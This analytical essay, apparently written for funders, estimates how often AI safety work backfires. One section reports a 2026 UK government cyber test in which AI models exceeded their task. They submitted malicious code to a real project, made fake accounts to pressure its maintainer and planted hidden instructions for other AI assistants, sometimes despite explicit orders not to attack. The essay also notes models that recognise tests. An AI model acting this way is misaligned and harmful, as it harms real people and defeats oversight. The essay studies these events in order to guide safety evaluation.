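AI safety work covers research, testing, policy, advocacy and field-building that aim to reduce harm from advanced AI. A funder can't sensibly use one backfire rate for all of it, because different projects resemble different past interventions. For example, a funder might receive applications to try a new way of training models to follow instructions, test whether a model can break into computer networks, campaign for a law on reporting accidents, run a fellowship for graduates who hope to join the field, and persuade governments to pause the training of larger models.

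| Kind of work | Nearest class | What carries over | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | Research programmes; for a single training method, product changes and new treatments | New methods often do worse than ones engineers have already tuned | A finding that makes AI safer can also make it more useful and more powerful |
| Testing of models | Safety tests of drugs and weed-control agents | Tests mostly catch the dangers that testers look for | A model can act on the outside world during the test, and may behave differently if it detects one |
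| Regulation and advocacy | Laws and precautionary rules | Regulators can misjudge a risk or push it somewhere else | One country's rule may change which country leads in AI |
| Field-building | Education and charitable programmes | Organisers can allot places by lottery and follow everyone up | A few people's later careers may outweigh everything else |
| Slowing or pausing | Moratoriums on nuclear tests and gene splicing | Rivals may carry on, and work may catch up afterwards | Companies pay for most AI development and compete to sell it |

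The fellowship fits its class best. If 200 qualified people apply for 100 places, the organisers can draw lots and compare the two groups five years later. They would learn whether the fellows did more useful research than the people who lost the draw, but they would probably miss the outcome that matters most. Suppose one fellow in 500 later starts a company that speeds up AI dangerously. A cohort of 100 would contain no such person 82% of the time, and the trial would then look like a success.

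Technical research fits less well. A laboratory can compare a new training method with its current one and drop the new one if it does worse, but it can't take back a method it has published. Training models on people's ratings of their answers began partly as safety research, and companies then used it to turn language models into popular chatbots. Researchers still disagree about whether that did more good than harm, and comparing two training methods couldn't settle the question.

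### The dispute over novelty

Some people would say these differences matter little, because AI will affect the world through the same hospitals, courts and companies as earlier technologies. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of its effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) treats AI as the same kind of technology as electricity and the internet.

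Neither essay estimates a backfire rate, but if the essays are right, the ordinary reference classes become much more useful. A mistaken AI law would do its damage over years, so legislators would have time to notice and amend it. Kapoor and colleagues also regard alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably act as people intend, as only one of several defences, and call resilience the most neglected. Much resilience work, such as helping hospitals recover from cyberattacks, would resemble public programmes that researchers already know how to evaluate.

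Critics of arguments about AI risk also object that an appeal to novelty can defeat any base rate. Whatever happened with earlier technologies, someone can reply that a sufficiently intelligent system would overcome the obstacles that limited them. Nobody has seen such a system, so no evidence counts against the reply. The critics add that historians with full archives still can't agree on what ended slavery, so we should put even less trust in armchair deductions about a technology that doesn't exist yet.

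That is a good reason to reject "AI is different" as a complete answer, but it doesn't show that the ordinary classes are the right ones. The slavery example is just as much a problem for them, because if historians can't say what ended slavery, nobody can judge whether the abolitionist movement helped or backfired and use that to predict anything else.

A claim of novelty is also easier to test once somebody says which feature is new and why it would change the backfire rate. During a British safety test in July 2026, an AI model created fake accounts to put pressure on a stranger, which a drug in a clinical trial can't do. This makes testing models different from testing drugs, but it gives no reason to think that a fellowship for graduates is unlike other fellowships.

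DiGiovanni goes much further than this, at least about the far future. Asked whether a theory of politics as good as twentieth-century economics would let us found AI safety movements effectively, DiGiovanni said it wouldn't, because a movement that succeeds in improving the far future is out of distribution, or too unlike the cases such a theory would explain. In the EA Forum thread that produced the beef and chicken example, a questioner suggested a closer class, movements that try to shape transformative technologies, and asked whether we would still be clueless about AI safety if we had a good theory of those.

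### Movements to shape a technology

The proposed class is appealing because its members, like people working on AI safety, tried to steer something powerful before anyone knew how it would turn out. But it can supply a base rate only if someone can determine which of those movements did harm.

Nuclear arms control is the largest case. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty may deserve much of the credit, or the superpowers' promises to defend their allies may have mattered more. Other parts of the record look worse. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961 and soon set off the largest bomb in history. A 1972 agreement froze the number of missile launchers, and both superpowers put more warheads on each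 missile. The Americans had begun doing so in 1970, so it's hard to say how many of the extra warheads the agreement caused.

Most people would probably guess that nuclear arms control did more good than harm, but that guess depends on what would have happened without the treaties, and a nuclear war in the next century could change the answer.

The control of recombinant DNA research, which joins genes from different organisms, is a smaller case and easier to judge. In 1974, American scientists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments that might create dangerous microbes. A conference at Asilomar in California replaced the moratorium with safety rules in 1975, and the US government issued guidelines the next year, then relaxed them as fears faded. No known outbreak came from the research. If the danger was never real, the moratorium delayed some biologists'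 work by a few months, though the rules may have sped the research up by reassuring the public and heading off stricter laws. The effect was probably small and good, but with the threshold at zero, an analyst could defend classifying the intervention as either a success or a backfire.

If we score both as successes, that record would still occur about one time in twenty even if 78% of such movements backfired. The result also depends on who chooses the cases. The movement against nuclear power belongs in the class too, and it probably led some countries to burn more coal, which kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does. Counting that as a backfire changes the record from no backfires in two cases to one in three.

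A thorough search of the historical record might find a dozen cases, including campaigns on CFCs, biological weapons and human cloning. These cases wouldn't be independent, because scientists copied methods from earlier movements. AI researchers, for example, drew up their own principles in 2017 at Asilomar, the site of the 1975 conference on recombinant DNA. If the outcomes had a correlation of 0.3, the dozen cases would provide about as much information as three independent ones. Even if none of them had backfired, the true backfire rate could still be around 65%.

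So the class is too small and too hard to score to give a useful rate. It is better as a source of examples of how such movements go wrong, which a funder can compare with the ways AI safety work might.

### Attracting the people who build AI

Warnings about a powerful technology could do harm by also advertising it. According to the AI researcher Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* alarmed Elon Musk, Bill Gates and other prominent people in 2014, and Musk then set out to build the technology and control as much of it as possible.

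Nuclear history has a close precedent. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard feared a German atomic bomb and drafted a letter, which Albert Einstein signed, urging President Roosevelt to support American research. Germany never came close to a bomb, and the United States built and used two. But many historians think that a British report in 1941 did more than the letter to start the American programme.

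Musk's part in AI raises the same doubt. He helped found OpenAI in 2015, but Google had bought DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory, the year before. If other rich people would soon have paid for a rival, the book brought the race forward by months. If they wouldn't have, it may have brought it forward by years. The same warnings also persuaded many people to work on safety. DiGiovanni's essays suggest that the harm would outweigh this benefit only if progress on safety were harder than progress on capabilities and more of the newcomers preferred to work on capabilities. If ten people start building AI for every one who works on safety, the warnings do more harm than good unless that one person can offset the ten.

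This route mainly concerns advocacy and field-building, and it is probably less important than it used to be. In 2014 a billionaire could learn from a book that advanced AI was worth building. By 2026 large investors already knew this, so another warning was unlikely to attract many people for that reason. A backfire rate for early advocacy, if we had one, would therefore be a poor guide to advocacy now.

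### Stories about misaligned AI

Another proposed way for safety work to backfire is through training data. Language models learn from text that includes years of essays and fiction about AI systems that deceive people and seize power. This might make a model more likely to behave like those AI systems, in which case the people who wrote about the danger helped to create it.

Researchers can test the effect of the stories much more directly than the effect of Bostrom's book. They can train two models that differ only in whether the training data includes the stories, and compare their behavior. If the stories matter, developers can filter them out or add stories about AI systems that behave well. The nearest class is therefore ordinary product defects, which manufacturers can find and fix. However, every developer would have to make the fix, and results from a small experimental model may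 not hold for a much larger one.

### The doomed climber

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Safety*, argue that safety measures could backfire because they work. They describe a rock climber, certain to fall, who asks for chalk when she is four feet off the ground. Someone who cared about her should refuse, because the chalk would improve her grip but couldn't prevent the fall, so she would only fall from higher up.

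Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure is certain to happen. A failure is an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to go.
3. With safety measures, we should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. If we expect an action to make things worse, we shouldn't take it.

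Cappelen and colleagues' argument leads to the conclusion that we shouldn't adopt the safety measures. They present this as a puzzle for people who find it repugnant, and challenge them to say which premise is false. They don't extend the argument to clean surgical instruments or aircraft checklists, because those don't obviously help anything become more dangerous.

The premise that failure is certain is the easiest to doubt. Cappelen and colleagues defend it by arguing that every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, and that each step closer to perfect safety is harder to achieve. They add that if AI's power to protect and its power to harm grow together, the power to harm will eventually get ahead for a while by chance.

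These are good reasons to think the risk will never reach zero, but that doesn't make failure certain. If the chance of failure starts at 10% a year and halves every year, the chance that AI ever fails is only about 19%. If the yearly risk instead stops falling at some level above zero, failure is certain eventually, and the time horizon matters a great deal. A steady risk of 0.1% a year adds up to 5% over fifty years and 95% over 3,000. In *AI Survival Stories*, a separate exchange with critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say they have thousands of years in mind. Someone who cares mainly about this century can therefore reject the premise without being especially optimistic.

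Cappelen and colleagues themselves illustrate a different weakness in the link between power at the first failure and how badly things go. A terrorist plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city, and we can save only the village. Saving it makes the first attack larger, because the town is now first, but we should still save it. The size of the first disaster is a good guide to the total damage only if an early disaster helps prevent later ones.

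That condition can be written as a formula. Let c₀ be the chance of a later catastrophe without the safety measure if nobody learns from the early failure, and let c₁ be the chance of one with the measure. Let s be the chance that an early failure leads people to prevent the catastrophe. Leaving aside the deaths in the early failure, which count in the measure's favour, the measure does harm when

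c₁ > (1 − s)c₀

A measure that would cut the chance of catastrophe from 50% to 30% does harm only if an early failure would prevent more than 40% of the catastrophes. The case against safety work therefore holds only if people learn a lot from disasters and rather little from safety research.

Cappelen and colleagues would resist this because they doubt that people can learn fast enough from failures. They also argue that if chalk is a mistake on one climb, it is a mistake on every climb. But a fall ends a climb, whereas AI development might continue after 10,000 deaths. If people would carry on regardless, letting the first failure happen early gains nothing. Cappelen and colleagues concede that the terrorist case becomes delicate once an attack on the village might make the town safer, and that the net effect of AI safety in such cases is complicated.

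Events in 2026 suggest that people can learn from much smaller failures. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, but nobody died. According to a commentary by Downes (2026), the break-in prompted *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay in which Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called on AI developers to slow down. Amodei (2026) also cited how fast AI had advanced since the summer, so the break-in was not his only reason. But if near misses can change minds, there is less reason to hold back safety measures until something kills 10,000 people.

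Whether safety measures raise the level of power at which AI first fails depends on the measure. In a LessWrong discussion of *AI safety*, one reader who develops alignment methods accepted the criticism as it applied to those methods. That seems reasonable, because a model that follows instructions reliably is also easier to sell, and Cappelen and colleagues note that AI which seems safe will attract more funding. Another reader objected that many people's main proposal is to pause AI, which the climber example fits badly. A pause is like stopping the climb at four feet, not like giving the climber chalk. If a pause holds, the first failure should happen at a lower level of power, so the argument favours pausing. Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on some AI research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences.

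Containment differs from the earlier cases. Cappelen and colleagues imagine fixing handles to the rock, which would help the climber go higher but also let her slow her fall, and they accept that the handles could be a great idea. Systems that watch a model and shut it down when it misbehaves might similarly let developers build more capable models while limiting the damage when one fails.

If this argument describes the main danger, the right reference class is protections that encourage people to take on more risk. Levees stop small floods, so people build houses behind them, and then a large flood does more damage. Putting out every small forest fire lets dead wood build up, which feeds a larger fire later. But aircraft also became larger as they became safer, yet flying is far less deadly per mile than it was. Nobody has counted how often protections of this kind end up doing harm, so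 the class gives no rate, but a funder can use the argument to identify which safety work to look at most carefully.

### A safety test that reached real people

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models. The models had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left them connected to the open internet and switched off some of their safety filters to see everything they could do. AISI's *Incident Report* says its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the problem within about an hour of discovering it. In 10 of the runs, a model had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

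In the worst run, described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created several fake accounts to press its maintainer to approve the code. It also tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of its 43 runs.

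Whether the test backfired depends on the threshold and on what counts as one intervention.

| Unit | What counts as a backfire | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Run, all models | Unsanctioned action against real people or organisations | 10 of 122 (8%) |
| Run, Mythos 5 | The same | 9 of 43 (21%) |
| Run, other models | The same | 1 of 79 (1%) |
| Run, all models | Reported real-world harm | 0 of 122 (0%) |
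| Whole evaluation | Unsanctioned action in any run | 1 of 1 (100%) |

The zero counts only actual harm, so it does not distinguish a near miss from a run in which nothing went wrong. If the maintainer had approved the code, it could have reached everyone who installed the software. For a funder who wants to know about the next test, the 8% is therefore more useful. "No harm" also presumably leaves out the time people spent dealing with fake accounts and malicious code, which would count at a threshold of zero.

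But AISI learned a good deal. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the attack in a simulation, adding more and more statements to the model's notes that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds, but it still attacked in every sample even after 16. When the notes also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would hurt real people.

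The July evaluation probably did more good than harm compared with running no test, although some of what it showed might have become known anyway. Alspach (2026) notes in *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* that OpenAI and Anthropic had already disclosed similar incidents. The evaluation looks worse when compared with the same test on a sealed network. The follow-up experiments ran entirely in simulation and put nobody at risk, and AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests.

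A sealed test may be unreliable, however, if the model can tell that it is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the replay because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. Weed researchers don't have this problem, because a beetle can't recognise a test and change what it eats in response. AI testers may have to choose between a safe test that the model recognises and a realistic one that can hurt people.

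### A six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effect. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about a twentieth of its length. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. In the forecasting model, research continues while the training run waits.

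Whether a delay of two or three days counts as a null result depends on how much is at stake. Suppose that delaying dangerous AI by a full year would cut the chance of a disaster that kills everyone by one percentage point. A delay of two and a half days would then cut it by about 0.007 points, saving roughly 550,000 lives in expectation. That would do more good than almost any charitable programme, even though the change in risk would be too small to detect.

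The harms are just as hard to see. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. About 170,000 people die every day, so if AI would eventually prevent half of those deaths, a delay of two and a half days would mean about 210,000 more deaths. On these invented figures the delay does good overall, but it would do harm if a year's delay cut the risk by less than about 0.4 percentage points instead of one, and a careful person could hold either view.

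Competition could also make a pause backfire. Downes cites a statement by Anthropic that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without achieving much else. If the new front-runner were less careful, a delay meant to reduce the risk might increase it, though six weeks may be too short to change who leads. Lifland's estimate covers only when dangerous capabilities arrive. It doesn't include whatever Anthropic does with the six weeks, which could easily matter more than the two or three days.

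Whether the six-week delay counts as a backfire also depends on what it is compared with. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Lifland estimates that keeping this up throughout the period when AI takes over AI research would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Lifland would go much further and pause AI research and development as soon as possible while trying to negotiate a slowdown with China. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. The six-week delay falls far short of Lifland's preferred policy, but it would be odd to call it a backfire for that reason, because Anthropic wasn't about to adopt that policy. The fair comparison is with training the model on schedule, and it isn't known whether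 the delay is better or worse than that.

### What a funder can borrow

For a new training method, the funder can use an estimate of between a third and a half for the chance that it does worse on the laboratory's own measure. About a third of Microsoft's software changes made the target measure worse, and slightly under half of new medical treatments did worse than established ones. A new alignment method is similar in that it has to compete with something engineers have already tuned. Such a failure does little harm because the laboratory can drop the method. No rate from these classes covers what happens after publication, when anyone can use the method for any purpose.

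An estimate of about 4% to 20% seems fair for the chance that a fellowship or training course leaves its participants doing less useful work than they would have done otherwise. The lower end is the 3.8% for crime prevention, which misses small harms. The upper end is the 19% of government nudges that moved the outcome the wrong way, some of them only by chance. The range doesn't cover the risk that a fellow starts a dangerous company. It would also work for other small, reversible efforts with a measurable result, such as redesigning a form for reporting AI accidents.

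Testing has no published backfire rate yet, although this should be the easiest gap to fill. AISI described its July challenge as a routine evaluation, so it has presumably run many others. If testing bodies published how many evaluations they ran and how many affected anyone outside, funders would soon have a usable rate of direct harm, which could be well under 1%. A rate for tests that wrongly reassure people would take longer, because it would mean waiting to see whether the models that passed did damage.

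Laws and public campaigns have no usable backfire rate. Nobody has counted how often laws backfire. The figures for mistaken warnings and needless precautions range from under 5% to about 42%, but they measure how often people were wrong about a danger, not how often they did harm.

This report gives no backfire rate for pausing AI development either. The nearest cases are the moratoriums on gene splicing and nuclear tests. Biologists mostly kept to theirs until they had agreed on rules, but the Soviet Union resumed testing bombs before there was any treaty, and that difference matters most. Someone deciding whether to fund a campaign for a pause would learn more by asking whether the main competitors would stop too, whether research would continue in the meantime, and what would happen when the pause ended.
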